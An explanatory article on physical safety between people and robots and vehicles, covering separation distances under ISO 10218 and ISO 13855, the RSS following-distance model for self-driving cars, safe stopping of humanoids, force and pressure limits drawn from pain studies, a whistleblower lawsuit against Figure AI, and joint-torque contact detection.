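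The calculated gap between a person and a robot is only as accurate as its inputs, as two published calculations show. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people approach a small arm at only 0.8 m/s, because the workspace is small. With the paper's other figures and even braking, the gap is about 0.35 metres, but an approach speed of 1.6 m/s would increase it to 0.53 metres. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a gap of 0.236 metres for a robot moving at 5 m/s, before adding the reach allowance and the error in the person's position. It assumes that the robot stops in 0.1 seconds over 0.05 metres, but a robot braking evenly from 5 m/s in that time would travel 0.25 metres, which increases the gap to about 0.44 metres. Anyone who copied the 0.05-metre figure instead of measuring the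 stopping distance would nearly halve the gap.

### The assumed walking speed

The formula is now part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, whose 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) locates the separation formulas in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it.

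ISO 13855, the general standard on how far safeguards must be from a hazard, also has a new edition. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula as

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

T is the total time from detection to standstill, D_DS is the reach allowance and Z covers supplements such as measurement error. K is the speed of approach, which is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a moving arm. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 0.5 metres, the designer may use 1.6 m/s instead, as long as the final distance is at least 0.5 metres.

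The worked example agrees with this formula. K × T is 1.6 × 0.4, or 0.64 metres, and the allowances bring the total to 0.94 metres. The 1.6 m/s speed is acceptable because 2.0 m/s would give 1.10 metres, well over 0.5. The remaining 0.25 metres in the example is the robot's own movement. The general formula leaves this out because it gives the distance to the edge of a hazard zone, which for a fixed robot already includes everywhere the arm can reach. The terminology has changed more than the arithmetic. The International Organization for Standardization, or ISO (2024), now calls the reach allowance "reaching distance" instead of "intrusion distance", and the method "speed and separation control". Where the two standards differ, the one written specifically for robots takes precedence.

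ISO describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but that experience comes from workplaces. ISO 13855 does not cover people under 14 or anyone who runs, jumps or falls. In the worst case, someone running at 10 km/h (about 2.8 m/s) could reach the arm a quarter of a second after crossing the example's protective boundary, while the arm was still moving at about 0.5 m/s.

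### A following distance for cars

A car in traffic cannot stop whenever another vehicle comes within its braking distance, or it would never get anywhere. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a rule that also takes account of the other vehicle's movement. They call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, and present it as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum distance is

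d = v_rear × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_rear + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_front² ÷ (2 × b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a. The first two terms give its travel in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, and the third term is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking as hard as the rule assumes it can, at b_max.

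Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and at most 8 m/s² by the front car. The minimum distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. For oncoming cars in the same lane, the minimum is the sum of the two stopping distances, or about 131 metres if each car brakes at 4 m/s².

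RSS calls a situation dangerous when two cars are closer than the minimum distance both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but the situation becomes dangerous only if one drifts too close to the other. Each car must then make what RSS calls a proper response. A rear car that has come too close must brake by at least b_min after its response time, and a car that has drifted must stop drifting. If one car fails to respond properly, the other must also try to avoid the crash, as long as doing so would not cause another.

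Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide if all of them follow the RSS rules. Two cars can collide only after their situation has become dangerous, and when it becomes dangerous, both still have room to respond. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification, a method of mathematical proof for software, to the rules for following and for oncoming cars. RSS is designed so that a car following it will not be responsible for a crash, but the car can still be in one. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbour who swerves into it.

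The proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than b_max. A higher value is safer but makes the gaps longer. With no upper limit, the rear car must treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows from 40 to 65 metres. Mobileye's researchers want regulators to set such values. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the assumptions that a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how fast they may be going and how hard they may brake. But it doesn't set the numbers, so two companies can both follow it and keep quite different distances.

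### What the rules gain by ignoring intention

Both rules assume the worst plausible movement, whatever the reason for it. The separation distance is the same whether a person walking towards a robot arm wants to fetch a tool or hit the robot. Similarly, a car needs the same gap whether the driver ahead brakes hard for a dog or out of spite. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) lists as a feature of RSS that considering the worst case removes the need to estimate what road users intend.

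A stopping distance avoids the problem that made the shop robot's attack detector so unreliable, because an engineer can set it without knowing the base rate of attacks. The engineer can measure the reaction time, braking distance and sensor errors, and someone else can check the measurements. Statistical evidence is much harder to get. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a company would need about thirty billion miles of driving to show that its cars cause no more than one death in a billion hours, and would have to start again whenever it changed the software. The RSS proof doesn't require that driving, but it covers only the car's decisions and assumes that the sensors are right.

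Distance rules also depend less on recognising what an object is. The test car in Tempe lost track of the woman's movement because its software kept reclassifying her. A distance rule mainly needs her position and speed, though classification still matters to some extent because RSS assumes different accelerations for pedestrians and cars.

The word "plausible" still involves a judgement. Assuming a walking speed of 1.6 m/s means accepting some risk to people who run so that robots stop less often. The rule for weighing false alarms against missed threats therefore applies here too, but when a committee picks the number rather than each time somebody approaches.

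A person coming closer than the limit is enough reason for the robot to stop, but it is far too weak as evidence to justify treating that person as an attacker. If a robot stops whenever someone comes that close, anyone can immobilise it by standing next to it.

### Crowds, blind corners and children

In a crowd, the robot arm in the example would hardly move. Its 1.19-metre limit covers a circle of about 4.4 square metres, even if the robot takes up no room. If people stood at random, the circle would be empty about 64% of the time with one person to every 10 square metres, but only 11% of the time with one to every 2 square metres. A slow robot that needed only 0.46 metres could move about 72% of the time in the denser crowd, but it would cover little distance. A robot working among people at that density therefore needs limits on how hard it may touch them as well as on how close it may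 come.

Even in factories, the assumptions behind distance limits cause needless stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these stops to the assumption that people keep moving at a constant speed. Its controller uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how small the gap will become while the robot stops, so the robot need not halt for someone who is already slowing down. This should reduce false alarms, but it replaces part of the worst case with a forecast, which can be wrong if the person speeds up again.

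Blind corners are harder because a car waiting to pull out beside a building can never rule out a hidden car going fast enough to hit it. If it assumed the worst, it would wait forever. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let it assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed. They make a similar allowance on motorways, where the vehicle in front may hide a stationary car. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers commonly follow much more closely than that. RSS lets the car assume that the vehicle in front is itself keeping a safe distance. If that vehicle swerves away at the last moment, the car may hit the stationary one, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may then be clearly responsible.

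The least comfortable part of the paper's model is that it allows an approaching car to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not jump out into its path. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it describes children poorly. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², a car at 30 km/h stops in about 8.5 metres. At 50 km/h, it would hit a child who appeared 10 metres ahead at about 43 km/h. A regulator could require cars to assume that a child is about to run out from behind every parked car near a school. Traffic there would have to crawl, which may well be the right choice on those streets but would be intolerable if required everywhere.

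Visible pedestrians get more protection. RSS treats a person standing in a residential street as able to set off in any direction. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the car must stay at least 0.5 metres away from them. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper says the car must not enter their path less than about 15 metres ahead of them, but its own figures give only about 5 metres. If the car enters the path from further away than the limit and the runner hits it, the runner is responsible. This seems fair for an adult, but a four-year-old cannot be expected to know the rule.

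The factory standards don't fill the gap for children either. ISO 13855 starts at age 14, and Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO 10218-1:2025 expressly excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public. The 1.19 metres in the example therefore can't be used to decide how far a six-year-old should stand from a robot in an amusement park. Even when a robot has enough distance to stop, it may feel threatening to a bystander, which can matter in law.

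### When stopping is dangerous

A humanoid robot can injure someone after its power is cut, because it balances by constantly adjusting its joints and falls without power. The distance limits described so far assume that a stopped machine is harmless, which is true of most factory machines, and the safest way to stop those is to cut the power. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and an engineer told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that one that lost power could "fall over and crush you". A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall can strike someone 1.7 metres away as it topples, which is further than the separation distance for the arm. The formula has no term for this, and ISO 13855 expressly excludes the risk of things falling under gravity.

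In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Siemens researchers Ding, Cui and colleagues tested how much of the usual safety equipment would work for a humanoid. They put a Unitree G1 in a partly enclosed area of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the beam, a safety controller wirelessly commands the robot to stop and stand still. Detection, processing and transmission normally take little more than 0.1 seconds. The robot then needs between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, partly because it may have to put down a raised foot first. The stopping time can't simply be shortened, because too abrupt a halt can topple the robot.

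The worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks nearly 1.8 metres. That distance is already one and a half times the arm's full limit, even before adding the robot's own travel, its reach or any errors. If the wireless link uses up the whole time-out allowed for a lost signal, the total rises to nearly 1.3 seconds. The team cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. These results are encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to show that falls are rare.

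Certifiers need much stronger evidence. Ding and colleagues used a conventional Siemens system for comparison, in which a pair of switches cuts the power, with a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure per 700 million hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for the software that keeps a humanoid on its feet. Ding and colleagues conclude that they can use established methods to assess the sensors and the controller, but not the robot's own role in stopping.

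Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulate stops from many postures and movements to train a neural network that estimates the chance that a stop will leave the robot standing, without falling or hitting anything. If the estimate drops below a set threshold while the robot is working, the robot stops before it reaches a position from which it can't stop safely.

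*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that allows a robot to stop upright only if two separate estimates agree that the stop will succeed. Otherwise the joints go into a damped mode, in which they resist movement, so that the robot falls under some control. Forcing a running robot to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall this way. In 179,650 simulated cases, starting from poses and movements recorded from people, the stopping routine succeeded 96.4% of the time. It succeeded in more than 94% of cases below 2 m/s, and the limit for recovery was around 2 to 3 m/s.

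A failure rate of 3.6% per stop would be terrible in a factory, though many of the starting positions were stranger than any a working robot is likely to get into. The check that decides whether to attempt a stop wrongly approved only 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. But if both figures cover the same cases, it must also have refused about a third of the stops that would have worked. Each of these refusals means the robot deliberately goes to the ground, which is a serious false alarm if someone is standing beside it.

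Manufacturers have simpler remedies. Neura Robotics told the Journal, in the article that Mint republished, that its 176-pound humanoid will try to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapse onto itself rather than topple over. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases with the battery at the bottom. Agility's humanoids work inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory, which avoids having to decide how close people may come. For now, cages and wheeled bases seem better wherever the job allows them, because neither depends on software working when a fault occurs.

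### The standard for robots that can fall over

A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover legged and wheeled industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. BSI, Britain's standards body, published the proposal, which describes the gap in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial settings.

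The work formally began in May 2025. In February 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and that Carole Franklin, who directs standards at the American trade body A3, expected publication in about May 2028. In June 2026 the project was at the committee-draft stage, and ISO listed the consultation as under way. National standards bodies normally still have to vote on a later draft, so the content may change and the date may slip. A second part, on installing such robots safely in a workplace, will follow.

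The draft scope of ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so the finished standard will not apply to the amusement park in Urumqi or the restaurant in Cupertino, where humanoids have made the news. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. If the reports that someone was steering the Urumqi robot by remote control are right, this second exclusion would also apply to that show.

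## Force limits when a machine touches a person

A robot in a dense crowd can't keep everyone beyond its stopping distance and still get work done. The alternative is power and force limiting, which allows a robot to touch people as long as the force and pressure of every foreseeable contact stay below limits for the part of the body involved. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how designers meet these limits. They use torque sensors and speed limits to restrain the arm, add padding and rounded edges to spread the load, and restrict the arm's range to keep it away from people's heads.

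The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that also gave the formula for separation distance. A specification has less authority than a full standard, and a contents list from DIN, Germany's standards body, marks the annex of contact limits as informative, meaning it is guidance. ISO 10218-2:2025 has since absorbed the specification. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, confirms that the 2025 standard contains force and pressure limits. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed ISO 10218-2:2025 as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive. Regulators will therefore presume that machines built to it meet the directive's safety requirements on the points it covers.

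### Blows and clamping

In a transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to move away, as when its arm bumps someone's shoulder. In a quasi-static contact, it traps or presses the body part, as when a gripper pins a hand to a table. People can bear more force in a brief blow, so the 2016 limits for blows are twice those for clamping, except on the head. For scale, 140 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of 14 kg.

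| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Force of a blow (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | Not allowed | 110–130 |
| Face | 65 | Not allowed | 110 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 140–210 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 220–250 |

The pressure limits also double for a blow, and a robot must meet both the force and pressure limits. Pressure depends on contact area as well as force, so a narrow edge can exceed the pressure limit with a modest push, while a padded arm can push hard without much pressure. At the breastbone, the pressure limit for a blow is 240 N/cm². A blow of 280 N is just within the force limit for the chest, but it would exceed the pressure limit if the contact area were smaller than about 1.2 cm².

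Although clamping figures exist for the head, DGUV wants designers to rule out contact with it, even in foreseeable misuse. If they can't rule it out entirely, they must minimize and measure it, and the machine must never touch the eyes or larynx. DGUV accepts clamping only of the arms and hands, and only if designers can't prevent it entirely. A trapped person must have a way to get free.

### The experiments behind the limits

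The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that ended in 2014. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. They pressed 29 points on each person's body, from the forehead to the calf, in three rounds.

DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes tests in which a machine pushed a rounded plunger, 14 mm square, against the subject's body with a force that rose by 2 to 5 N per second. The subject pressed a button when the pressure became painful. Instruments recorded the total force, how far the plunger had sunk in and how the pressure was distributed across its face.

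The force at which people first felt pain varied widely. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N, and the middle 80% of subjects ranged from 9 to 26 N. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N, and the middle 80% ranged from 35 to 102 N. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, and age made little difference. The tests left 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, so steady pressure up to the onset of pain seldom injures healthy adults.

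The pressure limits are less cautious than the term "pain threshold" suggests. They are set at the third quartile of the results, which means about three quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below the limit, so a robot that just meets the limits will hurt most of the people it clamps. At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 66 N/cm² and the limit is 110 N/cm².

DGUV's research institute derived the force limits from 180 published sources and aimed to stay below level 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the level for minor injuries. The doubling for blows also came from earlier literature. DGUV considered these values conservative, but it was already preparing further research on them in 2017.

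Behrens, Pliske and colleagues tested 112 people of working age at 28 points on the body for their 2022 paper, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They used a hand-cranked plunger to test clamping and a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg to test blows. They swung the pendulum into the subject slightly faster each time, until the subject said that it hurt. The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense up before the blow. The team left out the neck muscle because its doctors feared that a blow there could affect vital nerves.

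The new pain thresholds were often well below the 2016 force limits. The table compares the 2016 limits, in newtons, with those Behrens and colleagues proposed for blunt contact. The proposed limits are also third quartiles, for a workforce that is 70% male.

| Test point | Clamping, 2016 | Clamping, proposed | Blow, 2016 | Blow, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 280 | 110 |
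| Chewing muscle | 65 | 40 | Not allowed | 70 |
| Palm | 140 | 150 | 280 | 330 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 140 | 440 | 200 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the blunt probe was a foam disc only 3 cm across and a broader surface would probably hurt less at the same force. Still, the gap at the breastbone is large. Doubling the clamping limit to allow for a blow was roughly right on average. The ratio for blunt contacts averaged 1.8, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body.

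Behrens and colleagues also doubt the pressure readings from Mainz. They repeated the clamping test on a control group of 11 people, using a plunger of the same shape, and the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. The abdomen was the worst case, with a Mainz pressure of 335 N/cm² but a force of only 36 N. That force averages 18 N/cm² over the plunger's face of about 2 cm², and soft tissue should spread it fairly evenly. Eleven people are too few to replace the Mainz figures, but a separate study of 90 men gave results much closer to those of the control group. If the Mainz readings are too high, the pressure limits based on them are too lenient.

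DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the researchers have passed the impact results to the standards committees, for use in the next revision.

### From a force to a speed

Engineers can limit a robot's speed but can't directly set the force of a collision, so ISO/TS 15066 converts force limits, such as 280 N, into speed limits. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring, which represents the soft tissue.

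Suppose that the robot approaches at speed v. What matters is the energy of the two masses' motion relative to each other, which is ½ × μ × v². Here μ is the reduced mass, a way of combining the robot's mass m_R and the body part's mass m_H:

μ = (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H)

A spring of stiffness k, compressed by a distance x, pushes back with a force F = k × x and stores an energy of ½ × k × x², which equals F² ÷ (2 × k). The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. At that moment the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, so all the energy of their relative motion is in the spring:

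½ × μ × v² = F² ÷ (2 × k)

Solving for the speed gives

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

For the chest, the force limit F is 280 N. DGUV's guide gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, and ISO/TS 15066 gives it an effective mass of 40 kg. Under the specification, a robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts carrying a 2 kg object has an effective mass of 10 kg. The reduced mass is then 10 × 40 ÷ 50, or 8 kg, and the speed limit is 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s. A collision at that speed would compress the chest by about 11 mm.

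With an effective mass of 30 kg, the reduced mass is 17.1 kg and the limit drops to 0.43 m/s. Tripling the robot's mass reduces the permitted speed by only about a third, because the person's body also moves. Even an infinitely heavy robot could move at 0.28 m/s, because the reduced mass cannot exceed the chest's 40 kg. That is slightly above the 0.25 m/s limit for the reduced-speed mode in ISO 10218-2.

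The 110 N force limit from Behrens and colleagues would be far more restrictive. The 10 kg robot could move at only 0.25 m/s and the 30 kg robot at only 0.17 m/s.

The hand has the same force limits as the chest but very different speed limits. ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so the 10 kg robot could strike a free hand at up to 1.36 m/s without exceeding 280 N. A hand lying on a table can't move away, so the robot's full 10 kg counts, and the robot must move no faster than 0.32 m/s to keep the first peak of force below 280 N. Its motors must also not go on pressing with more than 140 N. This is why DGUV finds that trapped hands and forearms usually determine how fast a whole installation can run.

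Unlike a simple spring, real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some of the energy. Behrens and colleagues call a similar formula a considerable simplification, but cite other research that found it gave good estimates of the peak force. The formula also assumes that the motors don't keep pushing during the blow.

### Measuring a contact

Because the formula is only an estimate, integrators, the companies that install robots, are expected to measure the contacts that their risk assessment identifies. ISO/PAS 5672, a specification published in 2023, sets out methods for measuring force and pressure in contacts between people and robots. The usual equipment, described in DGUV's guide, is a force sensor behind a spring chosen for the body region, with a rubber-like pad to imitate soft tissue and a film that records pressure. The tester fixes the device where the body part would be,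 runs the robot into it at its programmed speed and samples the signal at least 1,000 times a second. For a blow, the tester takes the highest reading. For clamping, the continuing force must stay under the clamping limit and any brief peak under the limit for a blow. The installation fails if either force or pressure is too high.

Fixing the device makes the test stricter than the formula, because a free person would move away when hit. By the same arithmetic, the 10 kg robot moving at 0.63 m/s would hit a fixed chest-like spring with about 313 N and fail, and the 30 kg robot at its own speed limit would produce about 370 N. An integrator who relied on the formula alone might have to slow the robot after testing.

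DGUV found that changing the spring made little difference to the measured force, although the formula predicts 73% more force with a 75 N/mm spring than with a 25 N/mm one. The spring probably matters less than predicted because a robot that detects the contact starts to stop while the spring is still compressing, so its reaction time matters as much as the tissue. This mismatch is a good reason to trust the measurement over the calculation.

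The 2025 revision also divides industrial robots into two classes. Class 1 covers robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and Class 2 covers the rest, which IBF Solutions expects to be the vast majority. Safety controls on a Class 1 robot usually need only performance level b, which allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The old standard generally required level d, which allows fewer than one per million hours, regardless of the robot's size. The change should make small robots cheaper, but a robot's class doesn't account for what someone attaches to it. A US test-method report listed by StandICT.eu similarly warns that force-limited robots are not safe "out of the box".

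### Objections to the limits

Engineers who want faster robots object that contact can hurt without causing injury. Behrens and colleagues, who expect pain-based limits to make robots slow, cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain begins. Since speed is proportional to force in the formula, a limit based on injury could in principle allow three times the speed. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) studied a possible limit between the two, the most pain a person can bear. They pressed 29 points on the bodies of 40 men in their twenties, recorded when pain began and when it became unbearable, and checked for lasting pain and skin damage at least a day later.

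The objection is reasonable for limits that mark the onset of pain, but the 2016 limit for a blow to the chest does not. If pain at the breastbone begins at about 110 N, injury would begin at about 330 N, and the limit of 280 N is already close to that. Raising it would be reckless without much better evidence. When Behrens and colleagues wrote, only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people. Being bumped fifty times a shift is also different from being bumped once a year, and no worker should have to put up with such frequent bumps merely because they leave no bruises.

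Others worry about who was left out of the experiments. The Mainz subjects were healthy adults, and DGUV warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". Behrens and colleagues excluded anyone whose health might have caused complications, and Han and colleagues tested only young men. None of these studies included children. The usual reply is that these limits, like the separation distances, are meant only for workplaces. That is a fair defence of the standard, but it doesn't justify using its numbers elsewhere.

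For children, the formula gives a sensible answer only with a separate force limit, which these experiments can't supply. If a child's torso counts as 10 kg instead of 40 and nothing else changes, the permitted speed for the 10 kg robot rises from 0.63 to 0.79 m/s, because a lighter body is easier to push away. A child's height also matters, because an arm moving just over a metre above the floor would hit an adult's abdomen but a six-year-old's face, where the specification allows no blow. Until someone establishes limits for children, robots that perform near them should keep their distance or stay behind a barrier.

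Sharp tools can injure a person even at low force. A screwdriver tip with an area of 5 mm² would reach the breastbone's pressure limit for a blow at 12 N, and a blade can cut with less. Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads ISO's working group on industrial robot safety, asks in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether a weak robot handling a knife is acceptable. The specification rules this out. Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, list "no sharp contacts" among its requirements for power and force limiting, and Behrens and colleagues count a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. An integrator therefore has to cover the blade, fence it off or make the robot stop before anyone reaches it.

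So the rules do cover sharp tools, provided that somebody notices them. A later change of tool can go unchecked. For example, a factory may install a robot with a soft gripper, measure it properly and then fit a screwdriver a year later. DGUV calls for new measurements after a change of parts or program, but the robot will still run without them.

### Heavy robots that change tasks

Humanoids make that problem much worse. A factory robot may repeat one movement for years, so an integrator only needs to measure a few likely contacts. A general-purpose humanoid might carry a box in the morning and cutlery in the afternoon, with a different load, path and contact surface each time, so testing every combination is impossible. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

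A humanoid's weight alone is easier to deal with, because the robot could slow down whenever someone was near. If all 90 kg of it moves forward together, the formula permits a collision with a person's chest at 0.34 m/s, about a fifth of walking speed. But slowing down only helps while the robot stays upright, and limiting the force of its joints would not prevent a faster impact if it fell. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled freely, its head would be moving at about 3.4 m/s by the time it had fallen to 1.3 metres, roughly the height of an adult's chest.

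When a robot's tasks change, the best approach is to calculate the limits continuously instead of testing each task in advance. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose that a robot estimate its safety margin, defined as 1 − F ÷ F_max, where F is the contact force and F_max is the limit for that person and situation. A blow of 210 N to the chest, with a limit of 280 N, would leave a margin of 0.25. The robot would take an action only if a cautious estimate of the lowest margin was above zero, and would otherwise do something safer. This could cover untested tasks, but it depends on an accurate model of the contact, including what the robot is holding and which part of the body it might hit. Sharp or clamping contacts also need further criteria. For now, a low fixed speed and a soft covering are easier to verify.

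### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American company, involves a dispute over the force of the humanoid robots it plans to put in homes. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company dismissed him for warning executives about the robots.

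*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post, summarizes the complaint's main allegations. In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot allegedly produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee. Gruendel also alleges that the company had no proper system for reporting incidents, removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked, and cut back a safety plan after showing it to investors.

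Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it would "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court. Gruendel had received a raise and a favourable review a few weeks before the dismissal on 2 September 2025, which fits poorly with the company's explanation. But in June Gruendel had publicly praised Figure's approach to safety in a post about its battery, which gives some support to the company's side.

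The figure of 20 times the pain threshold is hard to interpret without the test records. It would mean 2,600 N if applied to the 2016 clamping limit for the forehead, but 1,300 N if applied to the limit for the face. The result also depends on the contact area and on whether the target could move. If the figure is right, the robot is a serious hazard, but so are many factory robots at full speed. It matters more whether anything reliably prevented the robot from moving that fast near people, and the alleged near miss with the refrigerator is more relevant to that.

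The court may never have to decide how dangerous the robots were, because Gruendel could win even if they were safer than the lawsuit alleges. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's blog post, explains that California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. The state also presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, though the employer can rebut that presumption. Gruendel has asked for a jury trial. When the post appeared in late 2025, Figure had not yet filed its response, and the allegations remained unproven.

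## Telling accidental, intended and hostile touch apart

A robot that stays within the force limits still has to respond when it touches someone, and the right response depends on the kind of touch. A worker who pushes against a robot arm may be guiding it, stumbling into it or attacking it. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) sets out steps a robot can follow to handle contact. The robot detects the contact, locates it, estimates the direction and strength of the force, classifies the contact and reacts. Afterwards it has to decide whether to resume its task.

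The first three steps need only physics and a good model of the robot. Classification and reaction also depend on context, such as the task and what the person is doing.

### Detecting a touch through the joints

Touch-sensitive skin adds cost and wiring, so many robots detect contact through their joints instead. *Robot Collisions* recommends a calculation called the momentum observer, and *A Mixed-Perception Approach for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration in Industrial Automation* calls it the most common method. In effect, it compares the torque expected on each joint with the torque inferred from the arm's movement.

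The momentum p of a single joint is its moment of inertia multiplied by its speed of rotation. The motor, gravity and friction change this momentum at a rate that software can predict. If the real momentum departs from the prediction, something outside the robot is probably pushing on it. The observer tracks the difference with a signal r, called the residual:

r = K × (p_measured − p_predicted)

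K is a constant that the engineer chooses. The prediction treats r as if it were an extra torque on the joint, so r corrects itself as it grows. The known torques appear in both the measured and the predicted momentum and cancel out, leaving only the outside torque τ_ext:

dr/dt = K × (τ_ext − r)

The residual therefore rises towards the outside torque and closes 63% of the gap in time 1/K. Using momentum avoids the need for acceleration, which most robots can only calculate by differentiating position twice, a process that amplifies noise. The method also works on a motionless arm, where a similar method based on energy can miss a sharp blow.

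In practice the residual is never zero, because the sensors and the model of the arm are slightly wrong. To set the threshold, Haddadin and colleagues run the robot for a long time without contact, record the largest residual at each joint and add a small margin. If the largest residual is 2 newton-metres (N·m) and the margin is 0.5 N·m, the threshold is 2.5 N·m. If 1/K is 10 milliseconds, an outside torque of 10 N·m crosses the threshold in about 3 milliseconds, and a torque of 3 N·m takes about 18. The robot would miss a steady push of 4 N half a metre from the joint, because the resulting torque of 2 N·m never crosses the threshold.

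A lower threshold would catch that push but cause more false alarms, especially because friction varies with load and temperature. Engineers can instead reduce K, which smooths out noise but delays detection. With 1/K at 40 milliseconds, the 10 N·m contact takes about 12 milliseconds to detect. The software in *TATIC* (2026) registers a contact only when its signal stays above the threshold for several consecutive samples. This prevents momentary false alarms but can also miss a very short tap.

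Errors in the model tend to change slowly as the arm moves, whereas a hard impact is sudden. A robot that filters out slow changes can therefore detect impacts with a lower threshold. But this also filters out a slow squeeze, which can trap someone, so the robot needs a detector for slow changes too.

### Finding where and how hard

A force on an arm twists the joints between the base and the point of contact, but not those further out. The contact is therefore on the segment just beyond the last joint with a clear residual torque. Suppose a straight arm has joints half a metre apart, and a force at right angles to it produces 16 N·m at the first joint, 6 N·m at the second and nothing at the third. The difference of 10 N·m over half a metre means the force is 20 N, so the contact is 0.3 metres beyond the second joint.

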